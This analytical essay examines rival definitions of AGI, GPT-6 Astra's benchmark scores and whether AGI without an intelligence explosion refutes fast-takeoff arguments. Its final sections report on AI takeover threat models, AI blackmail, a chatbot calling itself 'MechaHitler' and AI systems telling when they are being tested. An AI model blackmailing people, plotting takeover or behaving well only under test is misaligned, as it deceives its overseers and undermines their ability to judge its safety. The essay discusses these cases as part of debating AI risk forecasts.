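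Chollet, who had argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible, proposed a test of learning in 2019. He thought intelligence is the ability to learn new things efficiently, so knowing a lot is not enough to make a system intelligent. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with levels, which are listed in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, a "Competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues treated autonomy separately. They rated the chatbots of the time as Emerging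 AGI and AlphaGo as a Virtuoso narrow system. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that this scheme treats generality as a yes-or-no matter, and proposed five levels of generality too.

The most precise definition, from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measured this by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. The tests cover ten abilities worth 10% each, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing long-term memories. An AI cannot make up for such a gap by being superhuman elsewhere, so a system with perfect scores on the other nine abilities would still get only 90%. The definition does not require autonomy, and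 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises it for not stating whether performing well when prompted is enough.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, the meaning of "AGI" also affected Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the terms back to July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology that followed, because something so important was meant to benefit everyone rather than one investor.

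The charter's definition was too vague to settle a commercial dispute. According to press reports in December 2024, the companies had privately agreed on a financial test in 2023. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as the charter's standard plus the ability to earn early investors about $100 billion. A system could pass every test of intelligence and still fail this one if it was expensive to run or had strong competitors.

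Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and Fortune reported that Microsoft feared OpenAI would do so too early. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI had considered declaring AGI on the basis of an AI coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. The companies then agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI also extended Microsoft's rights to its models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI.

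In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI removed the AGI trigger altogether. Under the terms published by Microsoft (2026), OpenAI keeps sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI no longer needed anyone to verify a claim that it had reached AGI, and such a claim no longer affected what it owed Microsoft.

### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people hesitate to call the model AGI, adds that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered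 that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept.

His colleagues had recently given different answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company had not quite reached AGI but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, had said it was 80% of the way to AGI.

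On 6 September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

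In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive on the day of its release. He said he felt vindicated because it appeared to build symbolic models of its surroundings, as he had long argued AI should, but he doubted that it would do as well on open-ended tasks in the real world.

### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The main evidence for Brockman's claim was the ARC-AGI-3 test. An AI plays unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve all the games. Two leading models scored below half a per cent earlier in 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

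ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers. The first score used ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The second used a harness with OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories. With those features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

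Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model scored. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the earlier model used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still a large improvement in two months.

It is less clear which of Astra's scores better represents its ability. People playing the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the harness with OpenAI's features is arguably closer to the human test. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra missed more than a third of the available score.

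Astra was also surprisingly efficient. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions that successful players needed on each level. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people, and acknowledged that it had been wrong.

It nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores of 97% or higher for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The same list gives GPT-6 99.95%, so these scores probably also come from harnesses with the companies' own features.

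### What each definition implies now

Nobody has formally applied all these definitions to the models of late 2026. The verdicts below are therefore judgements based on the evidence available.

| Definition | What it tests | Do the best models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Breadth of work in industry and war | Partly: they can do much analysis, but not reliably run a business |
| Legg and Goertzel's circle, about 2002 | Breadth, at no fixed level | Arguably, and perhaps since the first chatbots |
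| Bostrom's superintelligence, 2014 | Skill far above human in nearly everything | No |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Autonomy and economic value | No |
| ARC Prize, following Chollet, 2019 | Efficient learning of any human skill | In ARC-AGI-3's games, yes; in general, not shown |
| Google DeepMind, 2023 | Breadth and skill, in levels | "Emerging" clearly, "Competent" probably |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Breadth at the level of a well-educated adult | Very probably not, because of memory |

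The argument that AGI arrived years ago rests on breadth. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers generality and level of intelligence separate dimensions. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. On these grounds, he and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Goertzel, who helped name AGI, is less impressed with Astra, which he says lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do himself, though faster.

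The charter's definition is much harder to meet. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese article on what would count as AGI's arrival, Wu (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics test but 41.4% on a test of office workflows. Claude Fable 5.2 also fell short on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, which leaves out physical work. Autonomy is limited too. According to Huxiu, Astra can complete 12-hour tasks alone 50% of the time, but only 70-minute tasks 80% of the time. An AI that ran a shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent and lost $62,000 in four months.

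Newer models would presumably score well above GPT-5's 57% on the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. But Astra lost what it had learned in an ARC-AGI-3 game when the run ended, so long-term memory would probably still keep it below 100%. DeepMind researchers reached a similar view of leading models in March 2026, using their own division of intelligence into ten abilities. They found the models better than most people at mathematics and recalling facts, but worse than ordinary people at learning from new experience and reading social situations.

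### Raising and lowering the bar

Critics of AI have often raised their standards after a machine met them. Musser writes that after each advance, from chess to Go to chatbots, the field redrew the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart. Merging AGI with superintelligence also raises the standard, because a system that would have counted as AGI in 2002 now has to be better than everyone at everything to qualify.

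Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, accuses Marcus of this. Marcus helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, then judged Astra by ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage. Forrester thinks several of those tasks would require superintelligence. However, Marcus made the bet at the end of 2024, so he did not invent the tasks in response to Astra. His case would be stronger if he said which of the two standards he would accept as decisive.

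ARC Prize also has a good defence, since it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI. Its next tests are more of a worry, because it is considering how to measure recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, and the members of the public who solved its games might well fail such tests. If it makes passing one a condition of AGI, it should say that it is asking for more than before.

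Others have used lower standards. Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Forrester's standard is also modest. The first of its four stages requires AI to act effectively only within a specific domain and under close supervision, which hardly seems "general". Forrester published these criteria in August 2025, so it did not fit them to Astra afterwards.

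OpenAI and Nvidia both gain if customers and investors believe that AGI has arrived. That is a reason to rely on outside tests, though it does not make the claim false. TNW reports that five figures in OpenAI's launch post changed after publication, mostly in Astra's favour. Forrester also has a commercial interest, since it sells advice on preparing for AGI.

Disagreement over whether AGI has arrived doesn't show that it hasn't, because people who test for breadth and people who test for economic value could still disagree about a system even if they both fully understood its abilities. Huxiu argues that the disagreement does show this, because nobody would dispute AGI's arrival if it had happened.

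### Proposals to retire the word

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the shared term "AGI" creates an "illusion of consensus" and encourages experiments that nothing could refute. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals instead. They particularly criticize OpenAI's charter for reducing scientific and social questions to economic ones.

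Some company leaders have also distanced themselves from the term "AGI". Altman recently called it "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) says the principles he published in April focus less on AGI than OpenAI's charter did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". In 2024 he described it as AI that matches or exceeds top experts in most important fields, works alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

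Amodei's description is more useful than the term "AGI" alone because people can check each part separately. But dropping the term altogether would make it harder to hold people to what they have already said. A prediction that AGI would arrive by a certain date, or that an explosion would follow it, should be judged by the definition the person used at the time. None of the definitions in the table directly covers AI research, the ability that matters most for an explosion.

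## Whether AGI without an explosion refutes the argument

By December 2026, three months had passed since OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said that AGI had arrived, and AI had not raced far beyond human ability. A critic can turn this into an argument against an intelligence explosion:

1. If AGI arrives, an intelligence explosion will quickly follow.
2. AGI has arrived.
3. No intelligence explosion has followed.

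If premises 2 and 3 are true, premise 1 is false, as long as "AGI" means the same thing throughout and enough time has passed. It is hard to meet both conditions. If AGI only requires breadth, it arrived by 2023 and there has been plenty of time for an explosion, but few people expected breadth alone to cause one. If AGI requires outperforming people at most valuable work, premise 1 is more plausible but premise 2 is false.

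Naam came close to this argument when he asked in September where the explosion was, though he claimed only that *narrow* superintelligence had arrived. Premise 1 resembles Vernor Vinge's science fiction, which Smith describes as having AI become godlike almost instantly once it passes some threshold.

A defender of fast takeoff could reply that current AI is not AGI, that the trigger was always skill at AI research, that the real threshold is superintelligence, or that the explosion has already begun. We can check these replies against texts from before 2020, since those could not have been written to fit what had happened by 2026.

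| Text | Ability that starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Far better than anyone at every intellectual activity | None given |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Doing AI theory as human researchers do | None given, but very fast |
| Chalmers, 2010 | At least as intelligent as an average human | Decades for the next step, perhaps years |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Roughly human-level general ability | Minutes to centuries, in three categories |

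Only Chalmers and Bostrom measured takeoff from something like AGI. Chalmers allowed far more than three months, and so did Bostrom, except in his "fast" category of minutes to days. Premise 1 therefore fairly describes the view of anyone who expected superintelligence within days of human-level AI, but not the views of Good or Yudkowsky, who used other abilities as the starting point.

### "This is not AGI"

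Whether this reply is fair depends on how the person defined AGI before. Someone who has always used the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter can say that current models do not outperform people at most valuable work. But someone who used "AGI" for any broad system, as the people who popularised the term did, would be changing the definition.

Even a fair version of the reply is incomplete. Current models lack several human abilities, and the defender has to explain which of these an explosion needs and why. An AI lost money running a shop in San Francisco, but no argument for an explosion depends on running a shop well. Long-term memory is a better candidate, because researchers learn from months of failed experiments, while GPT-6 Astra forgot what it had learned in a game when the game ended. A defender who names memory has found something the argument may need, and must then expect an explosion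 to become more likely once models have it.

### "The trigger was always skill at AI research"

Good required his machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, but the next step of his argument used only one, designing machines. A machine that excelled at this but was poor at poetry would have supported that step just as well.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky called Good's condition "sufficient, but far more than necessary" and worried that it distracted people from weaker conditions that would probably be enough. He wrote that an AI could be very good at computer science without being good at charming or manipulating people.

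He considered how little intelligence an AI might need to start an explosion. Natural selection cannot do computer science, yet it produced human minds by trying out perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. An AI that searched more efficiently than evolution might therefore start an explosion while still less intelligent than human computer scientists, because it could use each improvement to find the next. He also considered that an AI might contribute little to improving AI until it can do computer science properly, just as mice would hardly do better than chance at modifying mice.

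As an upper limit on the ability an explosion would require, he imagined an AI that matched John von Neumann at computer science, thought faster than any person and pursued many lines of work at once. If that AI could not build something better than itself, people could not either. His median guess was that an explosion would require significantly less ability than that, but much more than that of an improved optimizing compiler, which is a program that makes other programs run more efficiently.

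This reply was published 13 years before anyone needed it. It also limits what defenders can say now, because AI has been moving through Yudkowsky's range. Current models are far more capable than a compiler, but they are not yet his tireless von Neumann. METR found that AI could not by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Narayanan points out that in Anthropic's own chart of how far AI has automated the company's work, the top level was still at 0% in September.

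Suppose someone in 2013 gave a 60% chance that an explosion was possible at all, and thought it equally likely to start anywhere in this range. If AI has since covered 40% of the range without setting one off, that chance falls to 0.36 / 0.76, or about 47%. Anyone who relies on this reply should accept a reduction of this kind, though a smaller one if an explosion could have started without being visible yet.

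Yudkowsky's own method similarly implies that an explosion becomes less likely as harmless advances in AI accumulate. He noted that new AI systems keep going beyond every earlier combination of intelligence and amount of search, and that none had caused an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the next such advance had much less than a 50% chance of causing one, but that an explosion was much more likely at some point over several decades. He cited Laplace's rule of succession, which he later applied to the biased coin. Under this rule, something that has never happened in n attempts has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next. After 20 harmless advances, the chance of an explosion is about 5% for the next advance and 83% for at least one of the next 100. After 200 harmless advances, the chance for the next 100 falls to 33%. How far the chance falls depends on what counts as one advance.

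The reply is weaker if nobody says where in the range the threshold lies. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website of a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, admits that nobody knows how far AI is from the threshold. It says that a model three or four times larger might cross it, or that AI might need an entirely different design. Someone this uncertain about the threshold cannot be confident that each model so far was bound to be harmless.

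### "The real threshold is superintelligence"

If proponents raise the starting point of a fast takeoff to superintelligence, their claim has almost no content. AI would already be far beyond human ability by then, and the rise to that level is what the claim was supposed to predict.

Good's argument did start with something like a superintelligence, and it makes a real prediction, that such a machine would build still better ones. But the prediction doesn't cover the years before the first such machine, which ordinary human research might take a century to build. Anyone who defends only Good's version therefore has to give up the claim that human-level AI would leave people little time to react. Bostrom's book doesn't support this narrower version either, because the takeoff it describes ends when superintelligence arrives.

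A defender could say instead that the argument requires AI to be superhuman at AI research in particular. This condition is reasonable, and the argument would still predict superhuman ability in other areas. But this is a version of the reply about research skill, so it has the same drawbacks.

### "The explosion has already begun"

This reply is that AI has reached the trigger and something did follow. The best evidence for it is METR's finding that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Some people also point out that developers train models on the models' own criticisms of their answers. This training improves the model, but if people designed the method and the model doesn't change it, the process is no more recursive than AlphaGo Zero's practice games against itself.

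This reply fits poorly with the older texts. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky considered an outcome between fizzling out and FOOM unlikely, but a company that takes a year to double its pace is in that middle range. If an explosion starts this way, it supports the gradual forecasts of Christiano and Davidson and counts against the sudden jump.

People who say that the explosion has begun are also predicting further acceleration, which one doubling does not establish. If progress levels off, they cannot defend that prediction by saying that AI has yet to reach the trigger.

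### Is the human range narrow?

One reason to expect human-level AI to become superhuman almost at once is Yudkowsky's claim, in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), that the range of human intelligence is narrow. People usually picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky drew a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. He placed the last two almost together because their brains have the same parts and nearly the same design. When he showed this diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

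The diagram is about the similarity of brains, so drawing a conclusion about time from it requires a further step. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes that step as inferring that if the distance is small, the effort needed to cover it is small too, so AI progress around human level will seem very fast. Bostrom made this inference in *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that building a machine as smart as a village idiot would almost certainly take longer than improving that machine until it was much smarter than any human.

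Before the era of language models, Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, criticized this step in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She imagined a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. Someone building a first car might think that once it reaches two miles an hour, it will soon keep up with the fastest. But a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank that could be fixed in an afternoon, because it already has nearly all the design of a fast one, while the home-made car is about two centuries of engineering behind.

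People may differ in intelligence partly because some carry more harmful mutations. If so, similar brains would vary widely in ability no matter how hard it was to design a better one. Grace added that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living person's, yet AI passed the level of a dead human long ago without quickly surpassing living people.

This is a strong objection to the inference from brains, but the conclusion could still be true. AI Impacts therefore measured how long AI took to cross the human range at particular tasks. The chess figures come from its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the Go figures from its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and the other two from a summary it published in 2020.

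| Task | Part of the human range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than anyone | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than anyone | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Chess programs played like human beginners almost as soon as they could play at all. They then gained about 42 Elo points a year on average, rising from a beginner's rating of 800 to beyond the highest human rating of 2,882. Bostrom describes the opposite pattern, in which AI takes a long time to reach the bottom of the human range and then crosses it quickly.

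Bostrom was writing about general ability, though, and his order may be right for that. AI research began in the 1950s and took over 60 years to produce anything with an ordinary person's breadth. But his comparison would still hold if AI then took another 50 years to surpass everyone, so it gives little support to a crossing that happens "almost at once".

The answer also depends on where the measurement starts. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, notes that Go programs took twenty years to get from losing to children to beating the world's best, but only six months to get from first beating a professional to beating a champion. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play within days. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* argues that such training runs do not count as fast crossings of the human range, because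 Go programs had reached the level of weak players decades earlier. That seems right if the question is how much warning people get. But the same post allows that training time might matter more for a new kind of system, which could cross the range in a single run.

Language models have crossed parts of the range of human ability much faster than chess programs did. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, points out that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, while a recent one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel says that AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever a computer can check the answers and the AI can practise thousands of times.

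This is good evidence that crossings have become faster, but it exaggerates how fast they usually are. A task that researchers began working on in 2020 can appear in a 2026 list of completed crossings only if AI crossed the range within six years. The list leaves out tasks where AI passed the weakest people long ago but still trails the experts. AI companies have also spent far more on language models than anyone spent on chess, which explains part of the speed.

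None of the crossings in the table happened within days, and only some took a few years. On this evidence, someone who relied on the diagram to predict a sudden jump should be less confident, and so should a sceptic who expected language models to take as long as chess programs. People did most of the research in all these cases, so the record cannot show how long a crossing would take if AI did most of it.

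### Ability that is uneven

The diagram also assumes that a mouse, an AI and Einstein belong on one line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that they do not, because AI can be superhuman at one task and worse than a child at the next, and no single number can correctly combine the results. According to Huxiu, six well-known tests of GPT-6 Astra support six different conclusions.

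To see how this affects thresholds, suppose an ordinary person scores 100 at everything, and an AI scores 150 at mathematics, 120 at programming, 60 at learning from experience and 50 at running a business. The AI's average is 95, just below human level. If mathematics and programming count double, its average is 108, and it passed human level some time ago. If it must reach 100 on every task, it is still far below human level. Learning more about the AI could not settle which of these measures is right.

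There may be no single moment when AI reaches human level. This is a problem for the critic, who needs a date on which AGI arrived, and equally for anyone who predicts what will happen "soon after human-level AI". Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that a forecast of exponentially growing intelligence also needs a single scale, because otherwise there is no one quantity that could grow.

This argument does not rule out an explosion. A defender of fast takeoff can make the claim about the pace of AI research instead of general intelligence. Research pace has a more natural measure, which is how long a given improvement takes. But research ability is also uneven. An AI may write excellent code and choose poor experiments, so the defender has to say which of these skills the explosion requires.

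### Dropping the words

A general method can show how much of a dispute is about words. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* begins with an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and behind it. People who agree about how the man and the squirrel moved can disagree only about what the phrase means.

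Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word and looking for a disagreement that the two sides can state without it and that explains at least part of their dispute. If they find one, they should argue about that instead, and if they don't, the dispute was probably only verbal. When a word has two rival definitions, he suggests giving each its own label, such as AGI₁ and AGI₂, and asking what the two sides still disagree about.

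Suppose a critic says that AGI arrived with Astra in September 2026 and no intelligence explosion followed, and a believer answers that Astra is not AGI. "AGI" could mean AI that does better than most people on a wide range of written tests and unfamiliar games (AGI₁), or AI that can do all of AI research as well as the best human researchers (AGI₂). If neither side could use the words "AGI" and "superintelligence", each would have to specify an ability, a date and a rate.

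| | Ability | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Better than most people on many tests and games | September 2026 | No explosive change in the next three months |
| Believer | All of AI research, as well as the best researchers | Not yet reached | Vastly superhuman AI in under a year |

The believer's rate comes from an estimate in Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*. The estimate is based on the claim that training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, so a company that could train an AI researcher could run a great many copies of it.

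The believer can accept everything in the critic's row, and the critic can agree that AI has not reached the ability in the believer's row, so their disagreement about September was only about words. They may still have a factual disagreement about what will happen in the year after AI can do all of AI research. If the critic expects that year to bring two ordinary years' progress, the two can bet on it.

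The new wording can hide another verbal dispute, so Chalmers advises repeating the method. Narayanan's prediction that automating every *task* would cause no sudden break seems to contradict the believer. But he thinks people will keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. The believer counts that work as part of "all of AI research." AI could therefore take over every specifiable task without an explosion, as Narayanan expects, and cause one later when it can also decide what to work on. The two sides still disagree about whether AI will learn to do the work between tasks, and how much faster research would go if it did.

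Ordinary observations can refute a claim that specifies an ability, a date and a rate. Narayanan gives an example. In 2025 many people expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all of a company's code. Many companies have since reached that point, but they release software moderately faster and still need engineers. This refutes the prediction, and anyone who had named code-writing as the trigger for an intelligence explosion should count it against their view.

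### Sceptics who raise the bar

If AGI has not arrived, premise 2 is false and the absence of an explosion does not refute the fast-takeoff argument. A sceptic who keeps raising the standard for AGI therefore cannot argue both that AI is nowhere near AGI and that AGI came without an explosion, unless they say which meaning of AGI they are using each time. Someone who denied in 2023 that GPT-4 was AGI also cannot count the time without an explosion from 2023.

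The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still learn and reason much better. Few people would meet that standard. His point, stated without the word "AGI", is that current models need too much data and computing power. That matters for an explosion only if it stops them from doing AI research. A sceptic who thinks it does should say which part of that research the models will be unable to do.

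Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument counts against judging a model quickly from a silly mistake or a perfect test score, since it may be very capable despite the mistake or helpless at something the test didn't cover. *“Superhuman” Isn’t Well Specified* recommends asking narrower questions than whether a model is AGI, which is good advice whichever answer people want.

### Verdicts on the replies

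The reply "This is not AGI" is true by the stricter definitions, but it defends the argument only if the defender names the missing ability and shows why an explosion depends on it. Otherwise, the reply just defines AGI to exclude a counterexample, a move known as monster-barring.

The appeal to skill at AI research is the best reply. Yudkowsky published it long before the failed prediction, and Good's reasoning supports it. It can also be refuted, by an AI that does this research better and faster than any person without setting off an explosion. Its defenders should still be somewhat less confident than they were in 2013.

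If AGI arrives without an explosion, a defender of the theory can say that the explosion begins only at superintelligence. This protects the theory from refutation, but only by removing its prediction about what happens at AGI. Only someone who never claimed more than Good did can honestly make this defence.

The claim that the explosion has begun is premature. It may turn out to be true, but the evidence so far fits a single lasting increase in pace about equally well.

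The critic's argument therefore succeeds against people who expected broadly human-level AI to become superintelligent within days, if they accept that current models are at that level. It does not refute the argument for a software loop, because AI cannot yet do all the research that the loop requires.

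## The charge that these arguments cannot be refuted

Believers in an intelligence explosion can say that AI has not yet reached the level of ability that would set one off, and so far they are right. Some critics suspect that believers will always have an answer like this. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligence would kill everyone. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating human labour, so they have a commercial interest in the book being wrong, though their argument could still be sound.

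### What the essay says about alignment and takeoff

Yudkowsky and Soares think that today's training methods will produce AI systems with preferences very unlike people's, and that these systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues reply that a theory about training methods should make predictions about the systems those methods have already produced. They call a theory that only makes predictions about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make AI this capable behave in a friendly way, and then insisted that their theory had fitted the evidence all along.

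The essay also says that the theory most naturally leads us to expect AI systems to plot to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. This is hard to reconcile with the charge that the theory predicts nothing. Both complaints can be right only if Yudkowsky and Soares have a testable theory whose predictions have done badly, and switch to an untestable one when challenged. To show that, a critic would need an earlier text in which the two predicted plots by weak AI, and the essay quotes none.

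In a point-by-point reply to the essay, the LessWrong commenter S.K. argued that no existing AI could survive without people or take over the world, so an AI that tried would gain nothing. This is a fair reply, but it implies that people will catch more AI systems trying to take over as the systems get closer to being able to succeed. S.K. also thinks that AI systems can probably tell when they are being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests weak evidence of safety. Someone who accepts both points has to say what evidence would reassure them.

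The critics' explanation is also hard to refute. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence of "alien drives", including blackmail by one AI model and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is distinctly human. But people can be kind, cruel, honest or deceitful, so a theory that AI has human drives doesn't rule out much.

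Most of this dispute concerns alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That has little bearing on takeoff, because an AI could accelerate AI research even if it were perfectly obedient, and a hostile AI might never be able to improve itself.

The essay does discuss takeoff at one point. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried, and conclude that people will get only one try at making AI safe. Barnett and colleagues ask why the gap should be sharp. They give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can notice and fix problems.

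Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to captive dragons, which would roast their captors once grown, whether they had grown quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows how dragons would behave. The comparison still shows that their book's main conclusion does not depend on a fast takeoff. If AI took thirty years to go from human level to superintelligence, Yudkowsky's forecast of a sudden jump would be wrong, but he could still believe that superintelligence would kill everyone.

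### Barnett's earlier complaint

Barnett had already complained that researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, rarely made new predictions about the years before the catastrophe they expected. He thought several of them put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20%. He argued that anyone who understands AI well enough to be so confident should be able to predict something surprising that others can check sooner.

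This complaint does not apply to all fast-takeoff arguments. *AI 2027* makes dozens of dated claims, and Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable. The complaint is not entirely true of Yudkowsky either, since he expects no four-year doubling of world output before the world ends. In 2008 he also expected insights to matter more than hardware, which has held up badly, so evidence can count against his views. Barnett's complaint is fairer if it means that few of Yudkowsky's predictions would distinguish a coming jump from steady progress.

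People who have become more confident of a fast takeoff because of recent events should also be able to name events that would have made them less confident. This does not apply to people who became more confident by thinking an argument through, since it is possible to learn from reasoning alone, as mathematicians do.

### Testing an event that happens once

We can test a forecast of an intelligence explosion by testing its premises, even though nobody can repeat an explosion to see whether the theory holds. Similarly, we can check an astronomer's prediction that an asteroid will hit the earth by measuring its orbit, without waiting for the impact.

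A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that many claims about AI risk have to rest on logic, because the behaviour they describe may not appear until AI is very capable. Logic is legitimate evidence, but it can only make a conclusion as credible as the premises allow. If each of the five premises behind an intelligence explosion has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only 33%.

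Testing the premises works well for the software loop, because economists can estimate how strong the loop is. It works less well for a sudden jump that begins when AI can do AI theory, because the patterns that hold in AI research now might not hold once AI does the research.

### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky has also replied that it can be easier to predict where something ends than how it gets there. A person playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can be nearly certain of losing. Similarly, nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in a billion billion.

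Barnett accepts that such cases exist, but he sees no comparable reason to expect one particular outcome from advanced AI. Physicists know the half-life because they have watched many atoms decay, and chess programs have beaten people many times. Predictions about an end point also usually imply something about the years before it. Scientists who forecast the climate of 2100 also forecast it for 2040 and 2070.

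Even if Yudkowsky's reply is right, it cannot support the claim that takeoff will be *fast*, because that claim is about the path. We might be confident that AI will eventually far surpass people without knowing how. But someone who expects this to take months rather than decades after AI reaches human level is predicting what happens along the way. If the path is unpredictable, they should be unsure about the speed.

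### What sceptics predict

Kokotajlo also argued, in reply to Barnett, that if two theories make the same predictions until a certain date, they are equally untestable until then, so it makes no sense to reject one as unfalsifiable and keep the other. He thought it was more useful to ask whether *people* avoid making predictions and bets. He rated MIRI better than the average intellectual in this respect, but worse than some others who worry about AI.

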